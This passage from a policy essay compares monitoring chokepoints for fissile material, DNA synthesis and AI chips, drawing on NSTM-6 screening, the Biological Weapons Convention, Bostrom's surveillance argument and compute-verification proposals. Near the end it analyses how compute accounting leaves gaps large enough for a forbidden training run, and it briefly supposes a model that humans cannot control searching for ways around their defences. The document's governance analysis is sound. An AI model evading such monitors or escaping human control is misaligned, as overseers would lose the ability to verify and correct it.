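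Benchtop synthesizers could remove the provider from the process, since a laboratory that owns one can make its own DNA. To preserve screening, NSTM-6 requires the machine to get authorisation from a verified screener before each job. Manufacturers may allow limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified.

Proposals for AI chips that report their location rest on a similar idea. Both checks depend on a device that the customer owns, so they are only as good as the device's resistance to tampering. Both also begin with new equipment. Gronvall points out that NSTM-6 leaves out the many benchtop machines already in use, and that it encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs. The gap will narrow if old synthesizers wear out as old chips do and manufacturers in every country build the check into the replacements.

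Enzymatic synthesis also makes it harder to monitor DNA production by tracking supplies. Most made-to-order DNA still comes from a chemical process that dates from the early 1980s. The newer method builds DNA with enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions in living cells. It works in water instead of harsh solvents, which suits a machine in an ordinary laboratory, and several companies now sell DNA or equipment based on it. In 2004, George Church proposed tracking the supplies that synthesis machines consume. The two methods use different supplies, so a scheme like his would need to cover both and be adaptable to a third. Sequence screening avoids this problem because a dangerous sequence has the same letters whichever process makes it.

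This flexibility is an advantage over equipment controls. Export officials have to rewrite chip rules when the products change, but a screening rule can stay the same when a new kind of synthesizer appears, though it does need updating when the sequences change.

### Sequences that resemble nothing on a list

Comparing DNA sequences with a database works well when a dangerous sequence resembles a known one. Evolution tends to keep related genes similar, so software can often recognise an unfamiliar relative of a known toxin. Gammack warns that this method becomes less reliable as scientists use AI to design long, complicated stretches of DNA with no obvious natural relative.

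Published tests have found gaps in how screening software handles some AI-redesigned sequences, and screening companies shipped fixes before the results appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. The tests took place entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. AI design has since extended beyond single proteins. In August 2026 *Science* published work in which AI designed the genomes of 16 working viruses, which infect bacteria and might help to treat disease.

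One response is to screen sequences by what they do instead of what they resemble. The 2024 framework was due to make that change on 13 October 2026. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) reported in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that companies still did not have the guidance they needed. NSTM-6 replaced the framework in early November. NIST will now maintain the list of dangerous sequences and the algorithm for identifying them. NTI also wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences.

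A sequence's function is much harder to judge than its resemblance to another sequence. Software can compare two sequences in a fraction of a second, but what a new protein does in a living body is often uncertain until someone makes and tests it, which may be dangerous if it is a suspected toxin. Screeners must therefore choose between flagging many harmless designs, which adds to human review, and missing some harmful ones. Chemical inspectors face the same choice when they consider listing whole families of chemicals that include flame retardants.

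### One route among several

DNA synthesis is not necessary for obtaining a pathogen that already exists, because someone may be able to get it from nature or a laboratory freezer. Gronvall makes this objection to NSTM-6, which she thinks concentrates on synthetic DNA while leaving other routes open. She notes that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch.

Even the strictest screening of DNA orders would not have stopped the anthrax letters of 2001, if the FBI was right about their source. The letters infected 22 people in the United States and killed five. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an American army laboratory had sent them, and that the bacteria came from a flask in his care. A later scientific review found that the laboratory evidence alone could not prove where the bacteria came from.

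DNA synthesis comes closest to being necessary when a design is not found in nature. No sample exists, so somebody has to make at least the new part. But screening databases are least likely to recognise these sequences. Screening therefore works best on known pathogens, which people can sometimes obtain in other ways, and worst on new designs, which they may have to order.

The other tests also give mixed results. The minimum quantity is too small to monitor by weight, since a tube of DNA holds far less than a milligram. Counting the letters in the sequence works better, because one person needs a genome as long as the one an army needs. Smaller projects need less nerve agent, growth medium or chips, but their DNA orders can be just as recognisable as those of large projects. However, once a provider has shipped a piece of DNA, the customer can copy it indefinitely, so the monitor has one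 good chance to catch the order, and later stocktaking will not reveal a mistake.

DNA synthesis is not scarce either. Providers operate in many countries, and laboratories can buy their own machines. A monitor can easily track orders if the provider screens them and keeps records, but can't see orders placed with a provider that does neither. The chokepoint therefore consists mostly of rules, and it covers only the places where governments have written and enforced them.

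Defenders of screening can reply that most people who try to misuse biology will probably take the easiest route, and that for many of them this is a mail order. Whether they are right can be put as a rough formula. Suppose that a share p of dangerous projects would order DNA from a company, that screening catches a fraction c of those, and that someone whose order is caught still has a chance s of succeeding by another route. The share of would-be successes that screening prevents is then

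p × c × (1 − s)

If c is 0.72, the value Monrad and colleagues' targets would give, and s is 0.25, screening prevents about 43% of the successes when 80% of projects would order DNA, and about 11% when only 20% would.

There is little evidence about p. No publicly known biological attack has used made-to-order DNA, and in 2002 Chyba thought that existing collections were the easiest source for terrorists. This record counts against the defenders, but perhaps less each year, because the United States tightened its controls on laboratories that hold dangerous organisms after 2001, and synthetic DNA has since become much cheaper. Someone who learned biology mainly from an AI model would also be less likely than the scientists of earlier programmes to work near a collection. A high p is plausible for such people, but it is a guess about hypothetical attacks.

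Screening DNA orders is worthwhile even when other routes remain open, because it can help governments investigate. A customer whose order is refused can look elsewhere, but if the company also reports the order, investigators get a name and an address while the project is still short of material. The eight years of records that NSTM-6 requires could also help if a suspicion arises later or if investigators need to trace the source of an outbreak.

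Screening still isn't sufficient for the worst cases. ChinaTalk observes that a system can work 99.9% of the time and still fail catastrophically if one competent person finds the gap. None of the percentages above comes near 99.9%. Gronvall supports screening but calls it one tool among many. She would put more money into vaccines and hospital preparedness, which also help in natural outbreaks.

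## How does a chokepoint, or the lack of one, change what must be monitored?

Anyone who wants a nuclear weapon needs several kilograms of fissile material, and only a limited number of sites make or hold it, so inspectors can watch those sites without knowing who wants a bomb. In biology, someone can stay out of a DNA company's records by never ordering DNA. Where no input is both necessary and scarce, a monitor has to watch people and their activities, or a government can rely on defence and accept that it will miss some projects.

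### How many places are there to watch?

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations in 190 countries. It carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at these sites, an average of a little over two each.

This count leaves out most sites in the nuclear-armed states. A summary by JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows that the IAEA's conclusions for the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty covered just ten selected facilities. The count also can't include secret sites. The IAEA concluded for only 75 countries that all nuclear material, declared or not, was in peaceful use. For most of the others, it could confirm this only for declared material. Inspectors can't always reach declared sites either. The EU told the agency's board in 2026 that the war in Ukraine was preventing inspectors from verifying some declared material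 there.

Chip production has fewer sites to monitor. Ansari cites a 2023 figure of fewer than two dozen plants able to make chips on processes below 14 nanometres, including all the leading-edge plants. That figure excludes plants opened since and, more importantly, chips that have already left a factory.

There seems to be no full count of large AI data centres, but the number of chips sets a ceiling. If the world has S chips and a site matters only when it holds at least m of them, the number of sites that matter is at most

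N = S ÷ m

With 20.2 million frontier chips, at most 2,020 sites can hold 10,000 or more. The true number must be much lower, because the largest data centres hold many times 10,000.

In biology, even an upper limit on what must be monitored is hard to find. There seems to be no reliable worldwide count of DNA providers, and the best available figure for laboratories and similar sites is a rough estimate of 33,000, based on Iraq in the 1990s.

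| Places to watch | Number | What the number leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Sites under IAEA safeguards | over 1,300 (2024) | most sites in nuclear-armed states, and secret sites |
| Advanced chip plants | fewer than 24 (2023) | newer plants, and chips already sold |
| Data centres with 10,000 or more AI chips | at most about 2,020 | smaller clusters, which can work together |
| DNA providers | no reliable world total | benchtop machines, and other sources of pathogens |
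| Laboratories, breweries and similar sites | perhaps 33,000, probably far more | most of the biotechnology built since the 1990s |

Visiting 33,000 sites as often as the IAEA visits its own would take about 76,000 visits a year. Inspectors would also find it harder to know what to look for, since most of the equipment would be there for legitimate reasons.

### A treaty without inspectors

The treaties reflect this difference. Nuclear safeguards start from an inventory of nuclear material, while the Biological Weapons Convention defines banned weapons by their purpose. *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026) reports that the convention has 189 member countries but no independent inspection body.

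Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention came close to creating an inspectorate. From 1995 they negotiated a protocol that would have required governments to declare certain laboratories and factories. Inspectors could have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations. On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told negotiators in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft, and that redrafting could not fix it. He argued that the protocol would do little to reveal or deter cheating, because methods that work for other weapons don't suit biology. He also said that visits would put American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets at risk. American officials also worried that the protocol would weaken export controls.

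The argument about effectiveness has some force. The UN inspectors in Iraq had much stronger powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and they still could not fully account for Iraq's biological material. But they did show that Iraq's story was false, and many supporters of the protocol wanted visits mainly to make cheating riskier and more awkward. The trade-secrets argument is weaker, because chemical companies have the same concern and have accepted inspections since 1997. The United States did have secret biodefence projects, some of which became public that September. Inspectors might have found it hard to tell these projects from weapons work, which supports the American worry and also shows why other countries wanted visits.

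The protocol talks collapsed, and in December 2022 member states set up a working group to strengthen the Convention, with compliance and verification as one of its seven subjects. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), the group held its second-to-last session in August 2026, which left five negotiating days to finish its report. Delegates had made progress on a body to review new science but still disagreed about controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. The report will go to a review conference in 2027. The group can only make recommendations, so inspections are unlikely to begin soon even if its members agree.

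The UN secretary-general can investigate an alleged biological attack, but only after someone reports one. The procedures date from around 1990. In October 2026, Russia and 17 other countries, including China and Iran, asked for a review of them, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism*, 2026).

Van der Kley argues in an RSIS commentary that progress has also been slow because biological weapons have mostly been ineffective on the battlefield, so governments have had little interest in regulating the technologies behind them. He proposes that governments run a system for verifying DNA customers across all providers, with a shared database of orders so that police can spot suspicious patterns. The system would track people and what they buy, since there is no inventory to track.

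### Borrowing the nuclear model for AI

Proposals for AI treaties mostly copy the nuclear arrangement. Belfield wants an International AI Agency to check that each country regulates its frontier developers properly, much as the IAEA checks nuclear sites. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would stop countries without certified regulation from importing advanced chips. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers a similar bargain, in which countries get peaceful nuclear technology if they accept safeguards. Hatz describes a similar plan, "Chips for Peace", in which members regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to countries that stay out.

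Hatz's review also covers the Baruch Plan, a 1946 United States proposal for an international body to control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, by one account because it seemed designed to preserve American dominance. China could easily make the same objection to a chip agreement run by the countries that already lead in chips. Some critics in the review object more generally to comparing AI with nuclear technology, because AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies do much of the research. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because it shows which nuclear policies will not transfer.

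Belfield's plan assumes that frontier AI will keep depending on huge clusters owned by five to ten companies. He says the case for it would be much weaker after significant advances in algorithms or distributed training. Both have advanced since he wrote in 2024. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, at ordinary internet speeds. Those models are small by frontier standards, so Belfield's plan still fits the largest projects.

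### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

Bostrom considers how to prevent mass destruction if the technology for it needed no scarce input, as in his "easy nukes" story. He arrives at surveillance by ruling out the alternatives. Secrecy and bans on materials fail in that story, and punishment does not deter people who are willing to die or to see civilization destroyed. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual" and thinks it plausible that they number more than one in a million, which would be over 8,000 people today.

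Persuading half of them to change their minds would help surprisingly little. Nobody knows how destructive such a technology would be, so nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose that the number is equally likely to fall in any of several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers moves it by log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. The risk then falls by about

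0.3 ÷ 3 = 10%

if the uncertainty spans three orders of magnitude, and by 5% if it spans six. Bostrom gives the same range, 5 or 10%.

He concludes that governments would need to be able to stop almost anyone who started preparing an attack. To show what this might involve, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones. Software analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom suggests that the cost might fall to about $140 per person per year. For 8.2 billion people that is

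8.2 billion × $140 ≈ $1.15 trillion

or about 1% of the world's output, and thousands of times what the IAEA spends on safeguards.

He also argues for much stronger global governance, since every country would have to take part if a single attack could kill billions. The system would need to exist before the discovery, because there might be only days or hours of warning. One compromise is to build it and leave it mostly switched off.

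Bostrom doesn't recommend building this. He leaves open whether such a technology can be discovered, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it can't. He accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and expose people with unpopular beliefs, and that a world government in the wrong hands might never give up power. Even a system on standby makes oppression more likely. He doesn't say whether the protection is worth these dangers.

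Brewer (2022), in *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, concludes that worldwide real-time surveillance is not a good idea as things stand. Brewer argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that we need not assume technology will keep developing regardless. The first argument matters a great deal for moderately destructive technologies, but much less for Bostrom's worst cases, where one person could cause the catastrophe. The second is more promising, and Bostrom partly agrees with it. He would discourage work on laser enrichment of uranium, for example, because cheaper enrichment would remove a barrier to making weapons.

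Biological work would be very hard to monitor. A camera can show someone moving liquid between tubes, but not which organism is in them or why the person is doing it. The people monitoring would need to understand the work of every laboratory in the world well enough to recognise the one dangerous experiment, and they would get more false alarms as they watched more people and sites.

Governments are even harder to watch. The largest known biological weapons programme belonged to the Soviet Union, which already had extensive domestic surveillance. A panopticon run by national governments would have protected such a programme from leaks. Bostrom acknowledges that better domestic surveillance could make conflicts between states worse, which is largely why he also wants stronger global governance. His proposal therefore depends on an institution more powerful than any that exists, and on its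 staff not abusing that power.

Bostrom's argument is strongest as a conditional claim: if one person could destroy civilization with household materials, near-universal surveillance might be the least bad option left. No known technology makes that possible. Bostrom also suggests far less intrusive measures, such as background checks for staff in some kinds of biological laboratory and licences for amateur work. He notes that a dangerous technique may need special equipment and expertise for its first few years, so vetting a small group of specialists would give time to prepare other protection.

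### Defence instead of control

Defence doesn't depend on finding the project. It suits biology best, because an outbreak needs much the same response whether it began naturally or in a laboratory.

Early detection helps because infections multiply. If cases double every five days, health authorities who notice an outbreak 20 days sooner face a sixteenth as many cases. Growth makes it pointless to count bacteria in a freezer, but it also makes each day of warning more valuable. To end the outbreak, the average number of people that each patient infects must fall below one. If it starts at R and protective measures prevent a fraction p of infections, the condition is

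R × (1 − p) < 1

With R at 3, the measures together have to prevent more than two-thirds of infections. Good masks and clean indoor air can help from the first day, even if no one has identified the pathogen. Vaccines take longer. The first widely used Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was extraordinarily fast, but too late for the first waves.

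These defences do less against an agent that doesn't spread between people, because most of the victims may already have been exposed before anyone falls ill, although prompt treatment can still save many of them. An attacker could also weaken the defences by releasing a contagious agent in several cities at once. These gaps are reasons to have more than one defence, and the spending is useful in natural epidemics even if nobody ever attacks.

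International cooperation on defence is also behind schedule. The World Health Organization's members adopted a Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left out an annex on sharing pathogens and the vaccines made from them. Mondaq's *The Pathogen Access And Benefit Sharing (PABS) Impasse* (2026) explains that the agreement can't enter into force without the annex. Poorer countries fear they will hand over samples and then be unable to afford the vaccines. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that a seventh round of talks, in July 2026, also ended without agreement. Early detection depends on rapid sharing of samples, so this dispute may matter more for biological security than the talks on verification.

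Nuclear weapons, by contrast, have the poorest defences. Shelters and missile defences can save some people, but missile defences can't stop a device hidden in a lorry, and there is no equivalent of a vaccine against a blast. Bostrom suggests that adequate protection may never be possible. Fortunately, nuclear weapons also require fissile material, which is the input best suited to guarding.

AI falls between them. Software companies can repair flaws and banks can check unusual payments, and these defences work regardless of how many chips the attacker has, though repairs help only if users install them in time. It is much less clear what would defend against a model that humans could not control, since the model might search for ways around whatever people had prepared. Preventing someone from building such a model therefore matters more than preventing one more fraud. Chip monitoring also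 has the best chance of working here, because the first such model would probably need a very large cluster.

Deterrence works mainly on governments and companies, because they have something to lose and other governments can often identify them. If a government uses a nuclear weapon, there is usually an obvious place to retaliate. A biological attack may look like a natural outbreak for weeks, and investigators may never prove who was responsible, as the dispute over the anthrax letters showed. Records of DNA orders and chip sales strengthen deterrence by making people easier to trace, but they won't deter anyone in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even if it ruined them too.

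### If the minimum number of chips keeps falling

Anyone monitoring chips has to plan for the method becoming less useful. If the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third each year, the maximum number of sites worth watching triples each year, even if the world's stock of chips stays the same. Starting from 2,020 sites with at least 10,000 chips, the maximum would rise to about 6,060 after one year, 18,180 after two and 54,500 after three, which is well above the estimate for laboratories and breweries.

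It makes sense to start monitoring AI chips at the factory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one and partly because so few companies make the chips. It warns that monitors may have to watch sites with as few as 5,000 chips. If chips are registered now, they will already be on the list when the size threshold for monitoring drops, and monitors won't have to look for chips that have since changed hands. Ansari rates physical inspection as ready to use today, though it takes a lot of staff.

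Inspectors also need to know what the chips are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre records its jobs and a monitor checks the records, for example by running some of the jobs again on computers that both sides trust. The aim is to show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. For a site with 10,000 of the example chips, suppose that the monitor can verify 99% of a year's work. The unexplained 1% is 100 chip-years, and

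100 × 1.3 × 10^22 = 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is already above the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. If methods improve threefold in a year, the monitor would have to verify about 99.7% to leave no more room for a project than before. Accounting for compute therefore runs into the same trouble as accounting for plutonium, where a small percentage of a large flow is enough to matter.

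Another idea is to limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can answer users' questions but can't efficiently train a large model with the others. *Mechanisms to Verify* gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and very slow links to everything else. Counting chips could then matter less, because a data centre full of such groups would be much less useful for training. But according to Ansari, nobody has yet published an analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without harming other scientific computing. Better methods of distributed training would also weaken any limit.

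Better chips don't make interviews or rewards for whistleblowers less effective, because a project still needs people who know what it is for, and one of them may talk. Their testimony becomes more valuable as the hardware becomes harder to spot, though these methods are of little use against someone working alone.

At some point, the minimum hardware needed for a particular AI ability will fit in an ordinary office. Governments could keep lowering the monitoring threshold after that, but they would be searching private premises for common equipment, with many of the problems of Bostrom's panopticon and little chance of finding everything. It would be better to stop trying to control that ability and keep watching the large clusters, where new and more dangerous abilities are likely to appear first. The monitor should publish its estimate of when each ability will need too little hardware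 to control, so that software companies, hospitals and banks know how long they have to prepare.
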